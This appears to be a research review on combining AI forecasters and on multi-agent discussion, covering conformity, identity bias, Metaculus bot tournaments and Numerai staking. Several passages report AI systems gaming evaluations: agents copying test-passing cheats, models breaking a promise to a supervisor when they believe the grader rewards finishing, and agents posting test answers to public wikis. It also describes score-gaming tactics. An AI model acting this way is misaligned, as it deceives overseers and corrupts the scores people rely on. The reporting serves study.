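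Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, had three models estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of one answer from each model was generally at least as accurate as the combined answers of one model sampled repeatedly at different temperatures. For one photograph, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 guessed a person's weight too low and Llama 3.2 guessed too high, so the median was closer to the true weight than any of the three models' usual answers. Sampling at different temperatures gave no significant benefit and cost more.

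### A tournament won by a single model

A study of business ventures points the other way. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and asked AI models which would raise the most. Each model read short anonymous summaries and compared every pair of projects twice, making 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by the number of comparisons each won, then waited to see how much each raised.

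Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. Combining the three best models gave 0.69, and combining all 20 gave a lower figure. Combining Gemini with the best of three human investors gave 0.67. Only the combination of Gemini and GPT-5 Mini did better than Gemini alone, at 0.77, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

The group of three (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5) may have done worse than the pair partly because two thirds of the weight went to one model family. Apart from the weak GPT-5 Nano, the GPT-5 models' rankings had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with each other. An aggregator that gave each family half the weight would have stayed closer to the successful pair. With only 30 projects, however, the difference between 0.69 and 0.77 may also be luck.

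The comparison with Gemini favors the single model, because nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would win. A fair test would compare the ensemble with the model that looked best beforehand. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the tournament with 26 new projects, and GPT-5-high reached 0.69 and Gemini 0.63. The correlation between the models' rankings in the two tournaments was 0.54. Someone who had picked Gemini for its first result would have had a good forecaster the second time, but not the best.

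The result is still a good argument against averaging every available model. All the ensembles gave their members equal weight, so weak models made the combined forecasts less accurate. Thirty outcomes would have been far too few to learn 20 weights, but enough to identify the worst models and leave them out next time.

Csaszar and colleagues also ran four cheaper models ten times each on the second set of projects. Combining ten runs raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.51 to 0.55 and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.46 to 0.30. The average change across the four models was about zero, and none of their combined runs came close to the correlation of a single GPT-5-high run.

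### How long a weight lasts

Developers often replace a model before an aggregator has learned much about it. Peng and colleagues' data include GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all released in 2025, and GPT-5.4, from 2026. None of these studies applied one model's weight to its successor, so the evidence on how long weights last is indirect.

The evidence for weighting forecasts by model is mildly encouraging when the models stay the same. Douven's weights still helped on later questions, despite the contaminated training set. But the models' ranking changed considerably between the two Kickstarter tournaments, which were only weeks apart.

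Models with similar names can behave very differently. In the first Kickstarter tournament, GPT-5 Nano's rankings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.65 with those of related models and were much less accurate. On Douven's clean questions, GPT-5.2 rose from seventh place to third, while GPT-5.4 Mini fell from sixth to thirteenth. The weight an aggregator learned for one model is therefore only a rough guide to the right weight for another from the same developer.

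Starting again with each new version makes the combined forecast less accurate, because the weights have to be estimated from fewer resolved questions. By Elliott and Liao's formula, estimating weights for 15 models from 160 resolved questions raises the error variance about 9% above the lowest that any weights could achieve. With 40 questions, the increase is 35%. The loss is smaller on a benchmark like ForecastBench, where a group of models may share a thousand or more questions, than for an aggregator that forecasts a few dozen geopolitical events a year.

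Running each replacement model on old questions to give it an immediate track record would tend to overrate it, because a newer model is more likely to have been trained on text that contains the answers.

Running the old and new versions side by side on open questions for a while would be safer. Both are scored against the same outcome on each question, so the difference between their forecasts equals the difference between their errors, and the aggregator can measure it before the question resolves. If the two versions almost always agree, the aggregator can give the new one the old one's weight. Otherwise, it can start the new version at an equal share and adjust that as results come in.

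Knowing which forecasts come from the same model doesn't become less useful in this way, provided that operators report truthfully which models they are running.

### What a negative weight encourages

Negative weights could also give operators a reason to misreport, though none of these studies tested this. Suppose an aggregator takes a weighted sum of the agents' probabilities, and one agent's weight is −0.3. The agent estimates an event's probability at 80%. If its operator submits that estimate, the combined forecast is 60%. If the operator submits 20% instead, the combined forecast rises by 0.3 × 60 points, to 78%, much closer to the agent's estimate.

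This might appeal to an operator who wants to influence the combined forecast or who earns more when that forecast is accurate, but it would not appeal to one who earns money or standing from the agent's own score. If an event has an 80% chance, reporting 20% worsens the agent's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.52.

If the agent reverses its reports every time, the trick also gives it extra influence only until the aggregator's weights are next updated. Fitting the weights to the reversed reports changes the agent's weight from −0.3 to 0.3, a constant term in the formula corrects for the remaining difference, and the combined forecast returns to what it was before.

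If newcomers start with the same weight as everyone else, an operator whose agent has a negative weight can gain influence just by opening a new account. The aggregator can discourage this by starting newcomers at or near zero, but then forecasts from a good new model will also count for little at first.

Peng and colleagues forbade negative weights, which removes the reason to report the opposite of what one believes. It also prevents the aggregator from using one model's forecasts to cancel an error that it shares with another. That is probably a small loss, given how uncertain Douven's negative weights are.

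Rewarding agents for being different would give operators another way to game the weights. Suppose two agents' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If one operator adds random noise with a variance of 1 to its agent's forecasts, the correlation falls to 0.57, so the agent looks more independent although its forecasts contain no new information. Covariance weighting would lower that agent's weight, because the noise doubles its error variance and leaves the covariance at 0.8.

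## Experiments in which AI agents see each other's answers

An aggregator can use an agent's name without showing it to the other agents. In a discussion, the other agents may also see the name, which may change how they treat that agent's answer. Most experiments on discussions between agents use debates, in which agents read each other's answers and then answer again, usually with a majority vote at the end. Few of these experiments involve forecasting.

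### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests anonymity most directly. Five copies of one model answered a question. Each copy then saw its own answer and one other copy's, and answered again. The standard prompt labelled one answer as the copy's own "most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt listed both, in random order, as the opinions of two agents.

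Choi and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a weight on each possible answer. The probability that the agent chooses an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent sees an answer, it adds weight to that answer, and the amount can depend on who gave it. Suppose an agent has a weight of 4 on its own answer, A, and 4 on its peer's answer, B, and then sees both answers. If it adds 2 to each, it is equally likely to choose either. If it adds 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, the weights become 5 and 7, and it chooses B with a probability of 58%.

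The identity bias coefficient measures this imbalance. Among cases where two agents disagree, the gap is the share in which an agent moves to its peer's answer minus the share in which it keeps its own. The coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap with the anonymous prompt. In the example, the gap is 0.17 with labels and 0 without, so the coefficient is 0.17. A positive coefficient means that the label shifted the agent toward its peer's answer, and a negative one means that it shifted the agent toward its own.

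| Model | Graduate-level science | Medicine | Completing a passage | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The largest coefficient is for Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions. With labels, its agents moved to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept their own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%.

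The smaller coefficients are less certain. Identical copies cannot tell whose answer is whose once the labels are removed, so the anonymous gap should be zero on average. The observed gaps ranged from −0.16 to 0.11, so chance alone could explain both negative coefficients. Some of the deference may also come from the wording of the standard prompt. It introduces "other agents' opinions" and then includes an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" in the updated answer, which a model trained to follow instructions could treat as a request to change its answer.

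Hiding the labels left accuracy largely unchanged. Choi and colleagues explain this with their model of beliefs. If every copy has a 60% chance of being right, a peer's answer is also right 60% of the time, so seeing it leaves the agent's chance at 60% on average, with or without labels. Anonymity made the exchanges less harmful in some cases. With Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, correct agents adopted a wrong answer 64% less often when labels were hidden, while wrong agents adopted a correct one only 15% less often. But this affects only the questions on which agents disagree, and a majority vote can hide changes in individual answers.

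The labels in this experiment only distinguish an agent's own answer from somebody else's. They don't name a model or connect an answer to earlier ones. The results are therefore a reason not to tell an agent which forecast is its own, but they don't show whether knowing which peers are usually right would help agents.

### Names, titles and known experts

In a follow-up, Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor, programmer and general assistant, and asked them medical questions. Agents adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and the assistant's in 64%. Without labels, both rates fell by a third. But the doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate on their own, at roughly 80%, so the doctor had no real expertise for the other agents to defer to.

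Juergen Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested whether seeing model names affects how far agents move towards each other's scores. Three agents scored political statements on scales from −2 to 2, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their own scores. In some runs they also saw which model had produced each score. Agents running on Claude moved an average of 0.220 points towards the others' scores when names were visible and 0.230 points when they were hidden. The differences for Gemini, GPT and a mixed team were also negligible, at 0.003 to 0.018 points.

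The results changed when Dietrich also hid the name of the model that had checked the facts beforehand. Agents in teams of copies then moved towards each other more when names were visible than when they were hidden, while agents in the mixed team moved less. Political statements have no correct score, so this experiment can't show whether names affected the agents' accuracy.

Names have had larger effects when a model judges finished texts. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) switched the labels on texts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one comparison, Claude's text received a preference score of 60% under its true name and 18% when labelled as Gemini's. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found hardly any effect on factual questions. Qwen3 32B rated another model's answers to hard reasoning questions 2.4 points higher when the author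 was named, but this could be chance because there were only ten answers. If names matter most when a judge cannot check the answer, forecasts are vulnerable, because nobody can check them until the outcome is known.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on what happens when a team knows which member is the expert. Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. One problem was to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht. One agent received the US Coast Guard's reasoning about the items, and in some runs the researchers told the team which agent that was. Identifying the expert helped only modestly, and the team still did much worse than the expert working alone.

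On exam-style benchmarks with stronger models, teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. In the transcripts, agents negotiated a middle position between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams lost more of the expert's advantage. According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The agents' habit of compromising also protected the team, so a member instructed to sabotage it did little damage.

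An aggregator that knows which agent is the expert can avoid this problem by giving that agent's forecast more weight, even if the other agents don't defer to it. The agents in these experiments never saw their peers' past accuracy, although that information helped the human groups that estimated correlations from scatter plots.

### Three models that read each other's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested AI forecasters on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, all of which resolved after the models' training had ended. In groups of three, each agent made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

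Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of them. The researchers also gave the agents background information from comments on Metaculus, either the same information to all three or a different part to each. The table shows the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69.

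| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

With the same information, the exchange improved the mixed groups' log loss by about 4%, roughly the same as raising the probability they gave to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The copies did not improve.

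The p-value of 0.017 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without correcting for multiple testing, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. However, the contrast between mixed groups and copies is fairly convincing. With shared information, their changes differ by 0.040, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.016. The copies' results also make it unlikely that the mixed groups improved just because they had a second attempt, since the copies had one too.

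Dividing the information among the agents made no clear difference to the value of discussion, which should have risen because each agent had something new to contribute. But this was a poor test, because the information hadn't significantly improved the agents' first forecasts, so there was little worth sharing. The earlier Polymarket experiment is better evidence, and there discussion helped more when agents had read different documents.

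Even useful private information may not come out in discussion. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everybody knows point to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining what each member knows privately. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models the problem with two rates. One is the net rate at which agents who reconsider move to the correct answer, γ. The other is the rate at which agents come to accept an answer that they have merely stated, *a*. Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold their disagreement at a rate below

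γ / (γ + a)

If *a* is 0.3, the limit is 25% when γ is 0.1 and 50% when γ is 0.3. As the model predicts, groups that withheld more dissent gained less from discussion, including on a hidden profile benchmark. Instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain. Turning off the models' extended reasoning also increased it, because agents that reasoned were more likely to accept their own earlier statements and less likely to reconsider a minority answer.

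### Answers that change anyway

When an agent changes its answer after reading its peers' answers, those answers may not be the reason. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice questions, then focused on 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering on its own, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

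Agents changed their answers 37% of the time when they reconsidered alone, 47% after seeing other agents' answers and 51% after seeing the reasons too. Without the first condition, all of the changes in the other two would have looked like the result of peer influence. The rate for reconsidering alone ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues looked only at cases in which the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 29% of these cases, the agent adopted one of its peers' answers after seeing them. This figure may still be slightly too high, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

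Reading each other's reasons made the agents' majority vote no more accurate than reconsidering alone. The majority was right on 76.2% of all questions before the second round and on 77.4% afterwards in both cases. Reading the reasons used 57% more tokens (the units of text that model developers charge for).

In a separate test, Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers and varied how many were right. Agents were right 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. Agents that follow the majority this closely add little to a vote and rarely correct a group whose majority is wrong.

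Accuracy can also fall after discussion for reasons other than conformity. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 648 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B had the correct answer after one round of discussion. In later rounds, 414 of them switched to an answer no peer had given, and only two adopted a peer's answer. The study could not explain the switches.

Results for discussion among small models look even worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna, who also ran the Fermi-problem study, report in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) that ten identical agents were no more accurate after debating than after correcting their own work alone, and were sometimes less accurate. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Agents adopted the most popular answer up to 85.5% of the time, and voting sometimes discarded correct answers that some agents had found. These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and no assigned roles, so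 larger models may do better.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from physics to explain how discussion can turn a weak shared preference into near-unanimity. Agents choose between A and B. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. In a large group, the next value is

m(next) = tanh(k·m + b)

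where b is the agents' own preference for A and k is their tendency to conform. Both are relative to the randomness of their answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose b is 0.1, so that an agent on its own chooses A 55% of the time. If k is 0.5, discussion raises the share choosing A to about 60%, where it stays. If k is 2, the share rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% in successive rounds. Above the critical value of k, which is 1, even a tiny preference can produce a large majority. The agents haven't learned anything from each other, but an aggregator that took the final vote as a probability would report 97%, when the agents' independent answers justified only 55%.

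Okawa tested this with questions that had no right answer, such as a choice between two symbols. Conformity produced near-consensus when the models' temperature was low and weaker consensus when it was higher, as the formula predicts. In a more realistic task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose shares for a portfolio. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American companies became a strong one within a round or two. Teams that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek also reached a biased consensus, but it was weaker than in teams of copies of one model.

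Mixing models also changed whose view prevailed in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Panels of judges read arguments for two opposing claims about science or technology, then decided which was true. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

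Neither discussion nor voting significantly improved the AI panels' accuracy, even with more judges, whereas weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%. Mixed groups therefore seem to avoid some of the harm that discussion does, but there is much weaker evidence that discussion makes them more accurate. The main result for forecasting is the small gain that Schneider and Schramm found.

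### Copying a cheat that was accepted

Agents that see each other's work can also learn to game the scoring. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could respond honestly, by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

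In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most of them, it labelled each program "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. These are some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it worked alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
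| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But when Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, they copied it far more often if it was labeled "accepted". The agents seem to have treated the label as permission. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that received an empty team record without that sentence.

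Agents that saw a cheat also learned how to do it, which probably explains why rejected cheats spread as well. The agents that cheated wrote their own code, so a search for identical programs would not have found the copying.

Agents carried cheating over to new problems when they remembered the old one. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem given to these networks.

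The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how readily cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

The names attached to cheats had little effect. Seeing a working cheat with no author named raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record labelled it as a teammate's, compared with 72 of 84 when it was labelled as their own earlier attempt. This difference fits the deference to peers that Choi and colleagues measured, but here too the label "teammate" came with no track record.

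Vaid's agents had no lasting scores and no rank to protect, so the experiments don't test reputational gaming. But they suggest that if a leaderboard showed the winners' forecasts, exaggeration could spread between agents even if operators didn't copy the winners' instructions. The analogy is limited because a program can pass a test within seconds, while a forecast may take months to resolve, and an agent usually can't make a false forecast come true. Showing agents each other's forecasts without scores would remove the "accepted" label, but it wouldn't stop all copying.

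### Learning what the grader wants

An agent could game its score without copying anyone if it had learned in training to produce whatever its judge rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well with a grader, usually an automated one. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that has learned to seek good grades behaves the same as one that has learned to do the task properly.

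*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that ignores the grader should not shift its behaviour towards what the documents say the grader prefers.

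In one task, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to finish its work. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Choices between two authorities who weren't graders changed comparatively little between versions.

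Højmark and colleagues used invented documents instead of instructions because a model may recognise a stated preference as a test. Their results show that more reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to the preferences it attributes to the grader. But they tested unfinished models without safety training, on tasks involving code and promises, not probabilities.

The effect on a forecaster would depend on how the model expected to be graded. As discussed earlier, rewarding forecasts for sounding reasonable encourages shading, and rewarding only first place encourages exaggeration. A model that had come to expect either reward might respond to it even in a single run, where it has no reputation to protect.

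None of these experiments gave AI forecasters a lasting public record and checked whether they misreported their beliefs to improve that record. Researchers could test this by adapting the laboratory game with coloured balls, in which the honest report is known. They could vary whether the agent expects to be scored by a fixed formula or by a judge who will form an opinion of its ability.

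## AI agents contributing under names outside the laboratory

Some AI agents already have lasting public records. Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots under account names. It offers $50,000 in prizes each season, and smaller contests bring the total to $175,000 a year.

### Bots in Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Outside developers owned 111 of the bots. Metaculus ran the rest, usually with the same instructions but different models, and barred them from prizes. Each question stayed open for 90 minutes, and Metaculus hid the forecasts, so bots had little chance to copy each other.

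The main measure is the peer score, which compares the probability a bot assigned to the actual outcome with those the other bots assigned. Suppose one bot gives an event a probability of 80%, two others give it 60% and 40%, and the event happens. The first bot scores 100 × ln(80/60) = 29 against one rival and 100 × ln(80/40) = 69 against the other, for an average of 49. A bot can't change its rivals' forecasts, so it gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

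Prizes could still encourage gambling if they went only to the winner, but Metaculus spreads them more widely. Its *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) reports that 19 bots shared $30,000, of which the winner got $7,550. There is also some evidence that cautious bots do better. Metaculus' review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that among the winning bots of autumn 2025, the feature most closely linked to doing well was a limit on how high or low a forecast could go (a correlation of 0.48).

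Some developers have also gamed the scoring of questions whose answers are always whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. Metaculus's form for such questions used to accept decimals, and some bots raised their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, without knowing any more about Airbus. People drawing their forecasts on a screen couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts these questions to a whole-number format when it notices the problem.

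These were the top five bots in spring 2026. Metaculus ranks them by total score, which rewards answering more questions, so the order differs slightly from a ranking by average score.

| Place | Bot | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| 4 | manticAI | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
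| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |

The intervals overlap so much that the results from nearly 300 questions don't show which of the top ten bots was best. Giving them different weights would mostly have rewarded luck. Two of the five also seem, from their names, to have the same maker.

Records were more useful for deciding which bots to include in a team. Metaculus picked the ten best bots on one set of questions, then took their median forecast on 99 others (or their average, if the answer was a number). It compared this team with ten Pros, people it had chosen for their forecasting records and clear explanations. The bots scored 1.25 points worse per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 worse to 2.37 better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a gap of 1.25 points would mean the bots gave it 69%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which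 would mean the bots gave it 57%. Bots running on newer models may have closed the gap since.

The best bot alone scored 4.5 points worse than the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points worse. Above ten bots, larger teams did worse, until performance levelled off at about 50 bots. Pooling all 173 bots regardless of their records was therefore clearly worse than pooling a few good ones.

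Shared models may explain why the third to tenth bots added so little. In a survey of developers, the ten highest-ranked outside respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. But Metaculus didn't report how correlated the bots' errors were. The developer of nostreambot, which came eleventh, included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of other models. Grok 4 was valuable in Mantic's ensembles for the same reason.

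As individuals, the Pros did much better than the bots, and nine of the ten beat every bot. But the Pros had three days per question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. As on Estimize, seeing other forecasts may have improved each person's forecast more than it improved the group's. That would help explain why the Pros were well ahead individually but only slightly ahead as a team.

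**People and bots compared.** Weighting human users by their records hardly improved on Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. The median of all the bots did much worse against the Pros. One likely reason is that Metaculus entered dozens of simple bots, some running on older models, to compare the models rather than to win.

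A bot's record is also harder to interpret than a person's. Outside developers could change their bots' models during the season, so one account's score may cover several models. Even bots running the same model can score differently. Metaculus's own GPT-5.1 bot scored 11.3 against the other in-house bots when set to high reasoning, but 4.6 on the standard setting. On its separate leaderboard of models, Metaculus counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages.

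### Staking money at Numerai

Numerai is a hedge fund that collects stock predictions from outside participants, most of whom it knows by account name. Numerai's *FAQ* explains that participants send the fund a list of numbers and don't have to share their data or code, so a prediction could come from an AI agent or an ordinary statistical program, and Numerai often can't tell which. Its experience shows how payments work for machine predictions of any kind submitted under account names.

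Participants can stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on their predictions. Numerai combines the predictions into a Meta Model, in which each prediction's weight depends on its stake. A prediction with no stake has no weight, however good the participant's record. But participants who predict well earn more NMR to stake, so they can gain influence, as in a prediction market.

Numerai's *Staking* gives this formula for its main tournament since 6 November 2026:

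payout = stake × (8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC)

A participant can gain at most 200% of the stake and lose at most 100%. NCORR measures how well the predictions match a target based on about 12 weeks of stock returns. NMMC measures what the predictions add to the Meta Model. According to Numerai's *Scoring*, both scores first remove the part of a prediction that a standard set of market exposures explains.

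Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* describes how the basic version of the second score works. Numerai puts the predictions and the Meta Model on the same scale, subtracts whatever the predictions have in common with the Meta Model, and measures how well the remainder matches the target. If *a* is the prediction's covariance with the target, *A* is the Meta Model's, and *ρ* is the correlation between the prediction and the Meta Model, the contribution is

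*a* − *ρA*

The table applies this to three imaginary models when *A* is 0.025. For simplicity, it uses *a* for NCORR and the contribution for NMMC.

| Model | Accuracy (*a*) | Correlation with Meta Model (*ρ*) | Contribution | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the Meta Model | 0.025 | 1 | 0 | 20% of stake |
| Similar but less accurate | 0.020 | 0.9 | −0.0025 | 8% of stake |
| Much less accurate but different | 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 32% of stake |

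The least accurate model earns the most because it adds the most, like the outsider among nine copies. Unlike a reward for difference alone, the formula pays nothing on average for adding random noise, because noise is unrelated to the target. Numerai's earlier proposal, *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, argued that participants who scored well on accuracy but persistently harmed the Meta Model should lose money.

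As in the wagering mechanisms described earlier, a participant gains nothing by splitting a stake between two accounts with identical predictions, because both the payout and the weight in the Meta Model are proportional to the stake.

An operator could also exploit the unequal limits on gains and losses by staking the same amount on two models whose predictions are exact opposites. If the formula gives one model +150% and the other −150%, the first gains 150% of its stake and the second loses only 100%, so the pair makes a profit even though the two predictions cancel out in the Meta Model. If neither result exceeds 100%, the pair breaks even. Under the previous rules, which limited both gains and losses to 100%, it would always have broken even. The scheme's profitability would depend on how often results exceed 100%.

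Numerai also planned to start reducing gains on 14 November 2026 for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. A model with no recent history would keep about 0.025% of any gain. This would discourage operators from opening a new account for each gamble, but only slightly, because a single earlier submission appears to count as a history.

There is little evidence on how common duplicate accounts are. In *Are there tournament rules that can be violated*, an undated post on Numerai's forum, a participant mentions a limit of 15 models per user and suspects some people might have several accounts. That limit evidently doesn't apply to everyone now, since Numerai's *RUSTYDATA* page lists 75 models under one account. Several have names that differ only in the final digit, such as rd42_20250907_3 and rd42_20250907_4, which suggests they are versions of the same approach. Operators therefore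 don't need separate accounts to run many similar models.

A model's history is permanent, which prevents the selective deletion that made some stock analysts' records look better. But a participant can start a new model with a clean record, and the best of 75 models will look good partly by luck. An account's overall reputation weights its models by stake, so failed models with no stake don't lower it if the others have stakes.

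Numerai says staking separates serious predictions from noise. Staking does make guessing costly, but a large stake can reflect wealth or overconfidence as well as skill. A fair test would compare the Meta Model's accuracy with that of an unweighted average of the same predictions and that of an average weighted by past accuracy.

### A social network of AI agents

MoltBook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote under account names. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts MoltBook's population at more than two million and tests whether the agents show collective intelligence. It defines this as a group doing better than its best member could alone, without anyone organising the group in advance.

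The researchers posted tasks through accounts that looked like ordinary members and didn't steer the discussion. There were three kinds:

- 2,158 very hard exam questions, to see whether agents could reason together
- 103 simple arithmetic problems with the necessary facts divided between comments, to see whether agents could combine information
- 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to post the next number

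The agents left no comments on 98.4% of the exam questions, 90% of the arithmetic problems and 70% of the counting games. At least one comment had the right answer for 0.19% of the exam questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

So the society didn't beat its best members by this measure, though Li and colleagues used the two models as stand-ins for the members and didn't test the actual agents alone. The result also reflects participation more than group reasoning. On the 35 exam questions that received comments, the discussions got three right, GPT-5.2 got five in one run and three in another, and Claude got seven in its first run. These numbers are too small to show whether discussion helped or harmed.

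Agents that did respond could often use what others had written. Of the 12 comments that tried to solve an arithmetic problem, 11 were right. But on the exam questions, 76.5% of comments were superficial or irrelevant. The researchers removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models. Three then answered more questions correctly, five answered fewer correctly, and one had the same score.

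Discussions elsewhere on MoltBook were also shallow, so the low response may not have been just a reaction to strange posts from unfamiliar accounts. Popular posts attracted more replies but did not start longer conversations. Nobody paid the agents for right answers or scored them on accuracy, so MoltBook tests how agents behave when they have names and an audience but little reason to be right. The study did not measure whether agents gave more attention to accounts with good reputations.

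### Agents writing to public wikis

In May and June 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents posted on a few small German wikis while taking timed tests that asked for figures from public statistics websites. Agents wrote down questions and answers so that others taking the same test could prepare. Each agent worked for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but the pages remained on the wikis.

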